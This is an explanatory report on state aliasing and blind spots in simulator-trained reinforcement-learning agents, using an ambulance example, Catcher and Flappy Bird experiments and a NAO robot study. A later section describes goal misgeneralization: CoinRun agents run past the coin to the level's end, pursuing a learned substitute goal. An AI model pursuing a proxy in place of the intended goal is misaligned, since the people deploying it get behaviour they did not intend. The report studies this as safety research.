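# State aliasing and the blind spots of agents trained in simulators

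## How an agent trained in a simulator sees the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well. The early attempts go badly, so engineers often start training an agent to drive a car or control a robot in a simulator, an artificial environment where a crash does no real damage. They then move the agent into the real world, where it acts on what it learned. The simulator rarely matches the world in every respect, and some mismatches are hard to detect because nothing in the agent's training could have revealed them.

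The usual example is an ambulance. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns to drive, turn and stop among ordinary traffic in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the agent should pull over when an ambulance is close by, but it keeps driving. Its driving skills are sound, but it perceives the road through features that came from the simulator, and in those features a road with an ambulance looks the same as a road without one. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), a longer treatment of the problem, illustrates the confusion with an ambulance and a big white car, which look the same to the agent.

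More practice in the simulator cannot help, because the simulator has no ambulances. Correcting the agent on the road is not a simple fix either. If a supervisor teaches it to pull over for an ambulance, it will also pull over for a big white car, because it cannot tell the two scenes apart. This merging of different real situations into one is called state aliasing.

### States, actions and values

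*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives the standard definitions of the basic terms. A state describes the agent's situation, an action is something the agent can do there, and the reward is the number it receives for doing it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Learning means finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible over the long run.

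A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the expected reward for each action in each state, and a function that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. An agent that knows the present state therefore does not need memory.

To compare actions, the theory assigns each one a value in each state, the Q-value, written Q(s, a). It is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best available action at every step after that. Rewards further off count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

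Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. If the agent's choice doesn't affect the next state, the second term is the same for every action, so the best action depends only on the immediate reward.

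Ramakrishnan and colleagues model the simulator as an MDP of this kind. Its states are defined by the simulator's features, which are complete within the simulator. An agent can therefore learn a policy that is optimal there, and all its scores will be consistent with that policy being optimal. Problems arise when the same features are used to describe a real road.

### From real states to agent states

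The real world requires a different model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The environment still has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, but instead of the state, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state and may leave out much of it. In general, this dependence can be noisy, so the same state can produce different observations at different times. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a simpler version for simulator-trained agents, in which each real state always produces the same observation and the possible observations are exactly the simulator's states.

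The link between world and agent is therefore an ordinary function, x = φ(s), where s is the real state, the full description of the situation, and x is the agent state, which is what the agent's features record of it. Engineers may design φ by hand when they choose which quantities the simulator represents. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns its own features during training, so nobody can specify φ in advance.

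Several real states can share one agent state. The table gives an invented example in which the features record the size, colour and distance of the vehicle behind.

| Real state s | Agent state x = φ(s) | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| White delivery van behind | Large white vehicle, 20 metres behind | Drive on |
| White removal truck behind | Large white vehicle, 20 metres behind | Drive on |
| Ambulance behind, siren on | Large white vehicle, 20 metres behind | Pull over |
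| Small red car behind | Small red vehicle, 20 metres behind | Drive on |

In the table, the real state always determines the agent state, but in the first three rows the agent state doesn't determine the real state. The presence of the ambulance is a hidden feature, a fact about the real state that the agent state does not record. The agent state also merges the van and the truck, but this does no harm because both call for the same action.

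Reinforcement-learning researchers have called this problem perceptual aliasing since about 1990. Kaelbling and colleagues also list "hidden state" and "incomplete perception" as names for it. This report uses the newer term "agent state" to mean only the agent's current observation, but recent theory uses it more broadly. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), it means any internal record that the agent updates as observations come in, such as a window of the last few observations and actions. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) use it the same way in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. For them, aliasing occurs when one agent state corresponds to two different beliefs, where a belief is the probabilities of the various real states given everything the agent has observed so far.

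A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current agent state alone. In an MDP, a memoryless policy can be optimal. In a POMDP, it may do worse than a policy with memory, because the best action generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions. That history grows with every step, however, and *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) studies memoryless policies because they are simple to implement and behave predictably. A deterministic memoryless policy has to take the same action in every real state that φ maps to the same x.

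### A running example

A simplified version of the ambulance case, with invented numbers, shows how much harm state aliasing can do. A large white vehicle comes up behind the agent's car. The agent either drives on or pulls over, and the encounter ends. Its choice does not affect the next encounter, so the Q-value of each action is its immediate reward. Driving on earns +1 if the vehicle is not an ambulance and −20 if it is. Pulling over earns 0 in both cases. The agent state does not record whether the vehicle is an ambulance.

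In the simulator every road is ordinary. Driving on earns +1 each time, pulling over earns nothing, and any competent learning method will settle on driving on. Now suppose that in the real world an ambulance is present in a fraction p of the encounters that produce this agent state. van Zuijlen and Antunes give the general recipe for the value of an action when the agent knows only its observation: take the action's value in each real state that could lie behind the observation, weight it by the probability of that state given the observation, and add up. For driving on this comes to

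(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−20) = 1 − 21p

while pulling over is worth 0 whatever p is. The two are equal at p = 1/21, a little under 5%.

When p = 1%, driving on earns an average of 0.79 per encounter, which beats pulling over, and an agent confined to this agent state can do no better. An agent that recognised ambulances and pulled over only for them would earn 0.99. The difference of 0.20 comes entirely from the ambulance encounters, which the merged agent always gets wrong. When p = 10%, driving on loses an average of 1.1 per encounter, so pulling over is the better rule. An agent that follows it is wrong on nine roads in ten, but gives up a reward of only 1 each time. Changing p can therefore change which fixed choice is better, but either choice will be wrong on some roads as long as ambulances appear on some and not others.

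Choosing at random does not help. An agent that drives on with probability q earns q · (1 − 21p) on average, which always lies between the results of always driving on and never driving on. In problems with many steps, a random policy can do better than any fixed one, as Kaelbling and colleagues show for a robot that would otherwise get stuck in a corridor, but an agent that makes a single decision cannot get stuck. The single decision also means that p in the ambulance example depends only on the traffic. In a longer task, the agent's earlier actions would help determine which real states it reaches, and therefore how likely each of them is behind a given observation.

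A blind spot is a state where aliasing leads to serious error. To decide which errors are serious, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a margin δ in their experiments. An action is acceptable in a real state if its Q-value falls short of the best action's by less than δ. An agent state is then a blind spot if the action the agent has learned there is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that map to it.

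In the example, driving on with an ambulance behind falls short of the best action by 20, and pulling over on an ordinary road falls short by 1. With a margin of 2, an agent that drives on has a blind spot and an agent that always pulls over does not, even where ambulances are so rare that always pulling over earns less overall. With a margin of 0.5, both agents have one. Whether an agent state is a blind spot therefore depends on which losses are judged tolerable when choosing the margin, as well as on the features.

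The definition of a blind spot does not depend on how often a real state occurs, so one ambulance in a million encounters creates a blind spot just as one in ten does. At p = 1%, the agent that drives on therefore has a blind spot even though it is following the best memoryless policy available to it. This is possible because the average reward weighs each real state by how often it occurs, while the definition depends only on the worst of them. The worst case is often the one that matters to a safety engineer, and the average can hide it almost completely.

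### Four accounts of the merging

The literature contains four accounts of how an agent comes to represent an ambulance and a delivery van as the same state. In the 2018 and 2020 papers, the simulator lacks a feature that the real task needs, so the agent has no input that could distinguish an ambulance. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, assume instead that the agent can sense the relevant feature but learned to ignore it because it never made a difference in the simulator. Research on perceptual aliasing suggests a third account, in which the agent's current input doesn't reveal the ambulance, but an agent with a memory could infer it from a siren some seconds earlier or from the cars ahead moving to the kerb. On the fourth account, any agent in a large world merges states, and this is mostly harmless; Kaelbling and colleagues observe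 that in a large, smooth state space similar states generally have similar values and similar best actions. The accounts differ on when the resulting errors are systematic, recurring whenever some identifiable condition holds, and when they are random, occurring independently of one another. An error that occurs with every ambulance looks like a random error in one encounter out of a hundred to anyone who can see only x. The accounts also differ on whether a more detailed simulator removes the merging. If the agent merely learned to ignore ambulances, adding some to the simulator might be enough. If it has no input for them, it needs the input as well. If the clue lies in the past, more detail about the present may not help, and if most merging is harmless, much of the added detail will separate states that the agent could safely have treated alike.

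## The view that the simulator lacks a feature the real world needs

Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute blind spots to features missing from the simulator. Its designers left out something that matters in the real world, and the agent uses the same incomplete set of features on the road. On this account, an agent that keeps driving in front of an ambulance has learned its task correctly. It found the best action for every agent state in the simulator, but one of those states covers two real situations that need different actions.

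### One set of agent states, two decision problems

In their 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues model the simulator as an MDP and the real world as a POMDP whose observations are the simulator's states. Training produces a policy, π_sim, that assigns one action to each agent state x, so on the road the agent takes the action π_sim(x) in every real state s that it observes as x. Because the agent observes every real scene as a simulator state, it always has an action to take.

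Researchers usually describe the gap between simulators and the real world in this way. According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), an agent usually observes the complete state in a simulator, but its observations in the real world leave information out. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists observations, actions, transitions and rewards as the four places where the two can differ, and warns that a mismatch in observations can systematically lower performance.

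A missing feature can also make other parts of the simulator look wrong. The simulated reward for driving on in front of a large white vehicle is +1, which is correct for vans. If 1% of such vehicles on real roads are ambulances, the average real reward is 0.79. The difference comes entirely from the ambulances, which have the same agent state as vans, but an engineer comparing the two numbers might conclude that the reward function needs adjusting. Changing the simulated reward to 0.79 would make the simulator accurate on average, and the agent would still drive on every time.

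The core of the account is a short impossibility argument. Let s₁ be a road with a van behind and s₂ a road with an ambulance behind, with φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) = x. A deterministic memoryless policy chooses a single action for x. If no action is acceptable in both s₁ and s₂, the chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of them. This holds however much data the agent had and wherever the data came from. Further simulator training therefore cannot fix the problem, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, and neither can training on real roads, provided that the agent keeps the same features and has no memory.

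The argument applies only where no single action is acceptable in both real states. This is true in the running example at a margin of 0.5 but not at a margin of 2, where always pulling over removes the blind spot without a new feature. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define blind spots only relative to the policy the agent learned in the simulator, so their definition covers both cases without distinguishing them.

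### One bad label and many good ones

Ramakrishnan and colleagues write the definition of a blind spot with a function A(s, a), which equals 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is not. Agent state x qualifies if

there is at least one real state s with φ(s) = x and A(s, π_sim(x)) = 1.

(The equation in both papers leaves out the condition φ(s) = x, which the surrounding prose supplies.)

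In practice the agent cannot apply this test, because it has no access to s. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use an oracle, a supervisor who sees the real state and judges each of the agent's actions. Each judgement applies to a particular real state, but the agent can record it only under the agent state x. A single agent state may therefore collect ninety-nine labels of "acceptable" and one of "unacceptable", all of them correct.

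The definition requires only one bad real state, so a single unacceptable label proves that x is a blind spot. An acceptable label proves only that one real state corresponding to x is harmless, and even after many such labels, another could still be bad.

Acceptable labels provide reassurance slowly. Suppose ambulances account for 1% of the encounters behind an agent state x, and encounters are independent. The chance that 100 labels in a row are all acceptable is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 300 labels it is about 5%. If ambulances account for one encounter in a million, the chance that 1,000 labels are all acceptable is about 99.9%. Acceptable labels limit how common the bad case is likely to be, but even a very rare one makes x a blind spot. To show that x is safe, someone would need a complete list of the real states behind it, which designers who have overlooked a feature don't have.

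Matheson's MIT News article on the research, *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (2019), describes a car that acts correctly nine times out of ten in the ambulance situation. A majority vote over the labels would mark the situation as safe, even though the one incorrect action shows that it is a blind spot.

A single bad label from a human, rather than an oracle, is strong evidence but not quite proof, because the proof rests on two assumptions that a human supervisor may not meet. First, the label has to judge the agent's own action. If the human drives while a program records where the agent would have acted differently, a disagreement may mean only that both actions were fine. Second, the label has to attach to the right moment. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note in their discussion of future work that people react slowly, so a correction may arrive after the action that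 prompted it and count against a later one.

### Why the simulator gives no warning

In the simulator, driving on in front of a large white vehicle always earns +1, so the agent's estimate settles there and stays there. On a road where 1% of these vehicles are ambulances, the true average is 0.79. Of the 0.21 shortfall, 0.01 would remain even for an agent that recognised ambulances, because it would earn nothing when it had to pull over. The other 0.20 arises because the agent treats ambulances and other large white vehicles as the same state. Neither part can appear in the simulator's logs, because the simulator contains no ambulances.

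One way engineers detect situations an agent can't handle is to estimate how uncertain its values are. A common version trains several copies of the learner from different random starting points and on different samples of the data, then treats disagreement among them as a sign that the agent should slow down or ask for help. For the large white vehicle, every copy has trained on many encounters that all gave a reward of +1, so every copy arrives at the same value. Their disagreement shrinks as simulator data accumulates, regardless of what is on the real road. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are misleading when the representation is incomplete, and that the resulting errors occur where the agent is highly confident.

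Novelty detection also fails. A novelty detector raises an alarm when a new input is too far from the training inputs, measured over the available features. When the ambulance is present, the agent's state is identical to one it met constantly in training, so the distance is zero and no threshold will set off the alarm. A detector that used raw camera images might well react to the flashing lights, but a car with that input already has a channel that records ambulances, so the missing-feature account would no longer describe it.

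Another precaution, domain randomisation, trains the agent on many variants of the simulator in the hope that the real world will resemble one of them. In the running example, the variants would differ in the size, colour and distance of the vehicle behind. The agent would learn to keep driving in front of more kinds of vehicle, but none of them would be an ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues group randomisation with the methods that assume the agent's representation is sufficient.

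That leaves correcting the agent on the road. A standard learning rule moves an estimate some fraction α of the way towards each new reward. The agent's estimate for driving on stands at 1 when it meets its first ambulance and receives −20. If α is 0.1, the new estimate is

1 + 0.1 · (−20 − 1) = −1.1

Pulling over, worth 0, now looks better, and the agent begins to pull over for every large white vehicle. Unless it occasionally experiments, it will keep doing so, because it has to drive on to collect the +1s that would raise the estimate again. Its average reward falls from 0.79 per encounter to 0. If α is 0.01, the same ambulance lowers the estimate only to 0.79, and the agent drives on in front of the next one too. The learning rate determines which mistake the agent makes, but no learning rate lets it treat the two roads differently.

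For this reason, Ramakrishnan and colleagues advise against updating the policy. Instead, they train a classifier on the oracle's labels to estimate which agent states are likely to be blind spots, using visible features such as a vehicle's size. The agent can then ask for help in those states.

### Two games with a feature removed

To measure the effect of a missing feature, the researchers needed a "real world" in which they knew what was missing. For each of two simple video games, they trained an agent on one version and then moved it to a modified version in which something the agent could not observe affected the rewards.

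| | Catcher | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Agent state | Paddle's horizontal position; fruit's horizontal and vertical position | Heights of the top pipe, bottom pipe and bird; bird's velocity; distance to the pipe |
| Reward in training | Screen width minus the horizontal distance between paddle and fruit | +10 for passing a pipe, −10 for crashing, +0.1 whenever the bird is above a set height |
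| Hidden feature | Whether the fruit is good or bad | Whether the pipe is copper or steel |
| Changed reward | For a bad fruit, the distance itself, and −100 directly underneath | At the special copper pipes, +0.1 for flying low and −100 for flying high |

In Catcher, a fruit falls straight down at constant speed, and the agent moves a paddle left or right or keeps it still. The training reward is highest directly under the fruit, so the agent learns to go there. In the modified game, the left half of the screen works as before, but some fruits on the right half are bad, and the spot directly under a bad fruit is the worst place to be instead of the best.

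These rewards also show what an agent could do without the missing feature. Suppose that a share g of the fruits on the right half are good, W is the screen width and d is the distance between paddle and fruit. Averaged over good and bad fruits, the reward at any distance above zero is

g · (W − d) + (1 − g) · d = gW + (1 − 2g) · d

and directly underneath there is an additional expected loss of 100 · (1 − g). With nine good fruits in ten, moving the last unit to stand under the fruit gains 0.8 from the distance terms and loses 10 to the penalty. The best fixed rule is therefore to stop just short of the fruit. An agent following it would avoid the large penalties while still chasing bad fruits that it ought to run from. It could not learn this rule in the training version, where stopping short never pays.

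In the 2020 paper, the researchers also stopped training one Catcher agent early, so that it played the training version imperfectly, and then ran it in the modified game with no help. It could do better there than a fully trained agent. They call this an artefact of the game and its rewards. An unskilled player sometimes stands still or moves the wrong way, which is the right thing to do when the fruit is bad. Still, the result is what one would expect if the agent's errors come from the features and not from poor learning, since the better the agent plays the training version, the more reliably it moves under a bad fruit.

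The clearest figures come from Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird between pipes by choosing at each moment whether to fly up or fall. In training, a small bonus for height teaches the agent to fly high and swoop down at the last moment when the gap is low. In the modified game, copper pipes close to the ground cause a heavy wind, and a bird that approaches one from above takes a −100 penalty. An agent that never asked for help scored about −319, compared with about +13 when an oracle chose every action.

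A crash subtracts only 10 points, so almost all of the difference must come from the −100 penalties, and −319 equals a little more than three of them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran the comparison twice, with a stricter and a more lenient oracle. Strictness should make no difference to an agent that never consults the oracle, so the difference between its two scores, −319 and −316, is a rough measure of chance variation. It is tiny beside the gap of more than 330 points.

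It is harder to say how much of that gap the missing feature explains, because the agent that scored −319 differed from the oracle in two ways. It could not tell copper from steel, and it was following a policy from a game in which no pipe was dangerous. In the running example, the missing feature's share of the gap depends on how common ambulances are. When they make up 10% of encounters, the simulator-trained agent earns −1.1, an agent that has learned to pull over every time earns 0, and an agent that recognises ambulances earns 0.9. Changing the rule recovers 1.1 of the total difference of 2.0, and only the extra feature recovers the other 0.9. When ambulances make up 1% of encounters, driving on is already the best fixed rule, so the feature accounts for the whole difference.

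Neither paper reports results for a Flappy Bird agent retrained on the modified game with its old features. The published rewards suggest that it would do much better than −319. A bird that approached every low pipe from below the height threshold would miss a few bonuses of 0.1 at steel pipes but never incur the −100 penalty, as long as it could still climb in time for the high pipes. The figure of −319 is a fair measure of what happens when someone moves a simulator-trained policy unchanged into a world with a dangerous hidden feature, but it probably overstates how much the missing feature lowers the reward of an agent that has had a chance to adapt.

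The games are limited as evidence in other respects too. The researchers themselves removed the fruit's type and the pipe's material from the agent state and then attached large penalties to them, so the agent was almost certain to do badly. The experiments measured the damage in two constructed cases and gave the researchers known blind spots on which to test their detection method. They did not measure how often the designers of actual driving or robotics simulators leave out a feature that matters. The "real world" in each case was a second version of the game, and the human supervisor was a program that already had the best action for every real state.

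The experimenters' choice of the margin δ partly determined the number of blind spots in a game. They computed how much worse each action was than the best one in every real state, sorted these losses, and set δ at a chosen percentile. For the lenient oracle in Catcher, they chose the 95th percentile, so only the worst 5% of possible mistakes counted as unacceptable. In Flappy Bird, they chose the 70th. The strict oracle accepted only the best action.

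The games are also very small, with an agent state of three numbers in one and five in the other. The 2020 paper leaves tests with human supervisors, with large and continuous state spaces, and with cars and robots to future work. Large state spaces make blind spots harder to define as well as to compute. Two real situations can produce exactly the same agent state when that state is a few numbers on a grid, but exact matches hardly ever happen when it is the output of a neural network fed with images. In that case, what matters is whether two agent states are close enough for the policy to treat them alike. Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose grouping similar states into clusters first, which makes what counts as a blind spot depend on how the clusters are drawn.

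### Later tests on people and on a robot

Two later studies moved beyond video games in different ways. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021), an observer with access to the full state watches a person or program perform a task and tries to infer which features they cannot perceive. The observer's model allows for two sources of error, missing features and carelessness, and calculates the probability of each combination given the recorded mistakes.

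The first test of the method used an agent in a grid of 100 squares. The agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it could not perceive colour and treated everything as green. It also took a random action 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the model assigned a probability of 70% to the correct answer, that the agent perceived its horizontal and vertical distance from the object but not the object's colour. The model was much worse at estimating how often the agent acted at random, and rated 40% as the most likely figure.

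In the other test, people studied a menu and then prepared the dishes from memory in a kitchen where the researchers had made salt and sugar indistinguishable. They consistently made the same substitution errors, along with ordinary mistakes such as forgetting an ingredient. The researchers report that the model could distinguish the errors caused by the missing feature from the others. A competent cook who cannot tell salt from sugar is in much the same position as the simulator-trained driver, so the account is not limited to reinforcement learning.

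The method requires an observer who already knows every relevant feature and the best action in every situation. That is reasonable when an expert is diagnosing a trainee or a driver with a blocked view. The method is less useful to simulator designers, who could have added the ambulance feature if they had known it was relevant.

Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, studied the question on a physical robot, the two-legged humanoid NAO. They trained it in a deliberately crude simulator that represents the robot as a point moving on a flat surface, with four numbers for its position and velocity. The robot's full state has 30 numbers, including the configuration of its joints. Like Ramakrishnan and colleagues, they use a function φ to map real states to simulator states. In their example of aliasing, a robot standing steadily and a robot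 about to topple after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity but need very different commands.

One task was to walk through a maze to a goal area without touching the walls, and the other was to kick a ball into a goal within 30 seconds. Policies moved straight from the crude simulator to the robot succeeded in 27% of the maze trials and 7% of the kicking trials. Domain randomisation raised these rates only to 33% and 12%. When the researchers used recordings from the real robot to correct the simulator, and gave the policy a memory of earlier states, the rates rose to 73% and 56%.

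The failures in the maze resemble the ambulance case. A point can pass arbitrarily close to a corner, so cutting corners is the best policy in the simulator. Most of the less successful policies took shorter paths, and Deng and colleagues infer that those robots were also trying to cut corners and were hitting the walls. This is better evidence than the games provide, because it shows how the missing variables affected real hardware on a real floor.

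The 27% figure does not isolate the effect of leaving out the joint angles, because the real robot also had slipping feet, delayed motors, noisy cameras and imprecise estimates of its own position, all of which the simulator lacked. There were also few trials, 20 for each of three training runs, and the maze results for direct transfer varied widely from run to run. As in the earlier studies, the researchers chose what to leave out, and their method requires φ to be known in advance. The joint angles were available to the robot, since they are part of the state that Deng and colleagues started from, but the policy did not receive them because the simulator did not represent them.

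## The view that the feature is sensed but the simulator taught the agent to ignore it

The NAO robot could measure its own joint angles, but its policy never received them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that receives the information it needs and ignores it. Its sensors register the ambulance, but its training in the simulator gave it no reason to use that reading.

This makes the blind spot more likely to be repairable. The impossibility argument in the previous section applies when the agent's features are identical in the two situations, but an agent that senses the difference and ignores it could in principle learn to use it.

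### The features the agent has and the features it uses

This time the researchers model the real world as an ordinary MDP instead of a POMDP. Every real state s has a full list of features F, such as the agent's lane, the distance to the nearest car, the distance to the nearest ambulance and the colour of the trees. The simulator contains only some of the real states, and an agent trained there comes to rely on a smaller set of features, F_a, which make up the agent state x. The distance to the nearest ambulance is still a hidden feature, because it is in F but not in F_a.

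A real state s lies in the agent's blind-spot region if

Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, π_a(s)) > ε

where Q\* gives the real-world Q-values, π\* is the best real-world policy, π_a is the policy learned in the simulator and ε is a chosen margin, like δ in the earlier definition. The definition now picks out real states instead of agent states. By the 2018 definition, the whole agent state "large white vehicle, 20 metres behind" is a blind spot, and a monitor that has only the agent's features must raise the alarm for every van. By the 2019 definition, only the roads with an ambulance belong to the region, and a monitor that reads all of F can raise the alarm for those alone.

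The ambulance detector in F can be imperfect. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a noisy feature that picks up 30% of ambulances. Suppose ambulances make up 1% of encounters in the running example and the feature gives no false alarms. An agent that pulled over whenever the feature fired would average 0.85 per encounter, compared with 0.79 for one that ignored it.

Nobody knows Q\* or π\* for a real road, so the method relies on a human driver, who has blind spots of her own. In the paper's example, she knows about ambulances but avoids motorways with large trucks. She demonstrates driving on roads where she is comfortable, and the agent records the demonstrations with all the features in F. A logistic regression predicts her actions from those features. The agent has been missing the features that help the prediction and add information to F_a. Where her action differs from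 the agent's, the method marks a blind spot of the agent if a missing feature is present, and otherwise attributes the difference to random human error. Two classifiers trained on these labels estimate who is more likely to be in a blind spot, and the other one drives.

### Ambulances and red trees

The researchers tested this in two simulated domains. One was a three-lane motorway, with 27 features each for the nearest cars, trucks and ambulances, five for the agent's lane and 20 for trees. The agent trained without ambulances, and the human's blind spot was trucks. Because the features describe each kind of vehicle separately, an agent that ignores the ambulance features would drive as though the ambulance's place on the road were empty, not as though a van were there.

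The other domain was a version of Catcher. The agent trained on red and blue fruits of a single size, so it ignored size. The human had seen only blue fruits, large and small. As a result, the agent's blind spot was large blue fruits, and the human's was small red ones.

In both domains the hand-off system earned far more reward than the agent or the human acting alone, and nearly as much as a benchmark that had used real-world rewards to learn when to hand over. On the motorway, rewards fell for all of them as ambulances became more common, because in some crowded states no safe action remained. When the human also made random errors, the hand-off system did better than the benchmark, which had learned with a human who made none.

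A difference from the simulator is not enough to create a blind spot. The trees were green in the simulator and red on real roads, but the right action is the same beside both, so the value gap is zero. A version of the system without feature selection learned to associate red trees with the agent's errors. Because every real road had red trees, it always gave the human control and did no better than the human alone. A novelty detector given every sensed feature would have the same problem, since it would react to the trees as well as the ambulance.

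These experiments show that the method can find an ignored feature under favourable conditions. The researchers had already included the ambulance detector in the feature list, and a trained program played the human's role. They leave deep networks, which have no such list, to future work.

### How a network comes to discard what it receives

In both domains the agent learned a linear Q-function, so each action's value is a weighted sum of the features. After each step, the learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the value of the feature. The ambulance feature is 0 in every simulated state, so its weight never changes. If that weight started at zero, the feature has no effect on the decision when an ambulance appears on a real road. "Learned to ignore" is slightly loose, since the agent never had a chance to learn anything about ambulances. In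 a neural network, where weights usually start at small random values, an input that was always 0 in training might also push the action in an arbitrary direction when it first appears.

An agent can also neglect a feature that was present throughout training, if something else predicted the reward equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of points. The agent's input was the screen image, which showed the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

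Such an agent still picks up many coins because they happen to lie in its path. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Without the baseline, 59% could be mistaken for partial success at finding coins.

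Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two components, one that chose actions and a critic that estimated how good a situation was. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, which was highest near the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The two components had trained on the same levels but learned different substitutes for the coin.

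Nothing in the training levels favoured the coin over the end of the level, so the agent learned to pursue whichever was easier to learn. In a maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape.

Adding a few cases that separate the two explanations can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. But a network can also ignore a distinction that rarely affects its reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a simple version of this. Suppose the total reward in every level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing a substitute goal reduces the reward in only a fraction α of the levels. A policy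 that pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average reward is at most α below that of the best policy. If training only has to find a policy within α of the best, it may therefore produce one that ignores the real goal.

The same is true of the ambulance example. If visible ambulances appear in 0.1% of the simulator's encounters, an agent that pulls over for them averages 0.999 and an agent that ignores them averages 0.979. Training that stops within 0.05 of the best result could produce either agent.

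Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in small maze games. In one, a mouse usually finds its cheese in the same corner. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the mouse kept heading for that corner until the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of training mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a second game, but only 1% in a third. It evidently depends on the task, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule.

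The learning algorithm also affects which distinctions a network preserves. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks trained on images of the same maze. One used DQN, which learns the values of actions, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The networks were identical up to their output layers, and both solved the maze. The PPO network's internal activity was similar for positions that called for the same action, while the DQN network's was similar for positions that played equivalent roles in the maze, such as matching points on mirror-image branches. Only 5% of the pairs of positions that share a best action are also equivalent in role. A third algorithm that learned values but collected its data as PPO does also produced the DQN pattern, which suggests that the objective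 mattered more than the data.

If this carries over to driving, a PPO agent trained where driving on is always the right action would tend to represent all the vehicles behind it alike, even if some of them affect later rewards. But states that produce similar activity are not necessarily aliased. In the maze, 38% of the equivalent pairs needed different actions, yet the DQN agent chose correctly, so its output layers could distinguish them.

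### Seeing the ambulance without knowing what it means

An agent might notice the flashing lights and still not know what to do about them. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that limited training creates a kind of partial observability even when the agent's input fully determines the state. They imagine a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure, and looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. The map always works in the training zoos because the robot has learned to read those particular maps. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the second-best strategy in every training zoo.

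Their formal model is the epistemic POMDP, named for the uncertainty that comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. Training data are usually consistent with many MDPs, and Bayes' rule gives each of them a probability. Each test episode then works as if it took place in one MDP, M, drawn from this distribution and hidden from the agent. The state of the epistemic POMDP is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's average reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward at test time.

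Suppose an agent meets flashing lights for the first time. Its training is consistent with a world in which the vehicle is just another van and with one in which driving on brings a penalty of 20. If the agent gives the second world probability q, it should pull over when q exceeds 1/21, the same threshold as in the running example. Here, though, q is the agent's own uncertainty rather than the frequency of ambulances. An ordinary agent trained to do well in the simulator never works out q. Even an agent that did would need a prior that allowed for vehicles with special rules.

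Ghosh and colleagues use a guessing game to show how ignoring this doubt can hurt an agent. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and loses 1 point for each wrong label until it gives the right one. A DQN agent trained on a fixed set of pictures chooses one label per picture and, if it is wrong, keeps repeating it. A version that worked through the labels by elimination scored the same in training and better on new pictures. For an agent with no memory, the best strategy is to guess at random with probabilities proportional to the square root of each label's likelihood. If one label is 80% likely and another 20%, it should guess the likelier one two-thirds of the time. Randomising helps here, unlike in the ambulance example, because the agent faces the same picture repeatedly.

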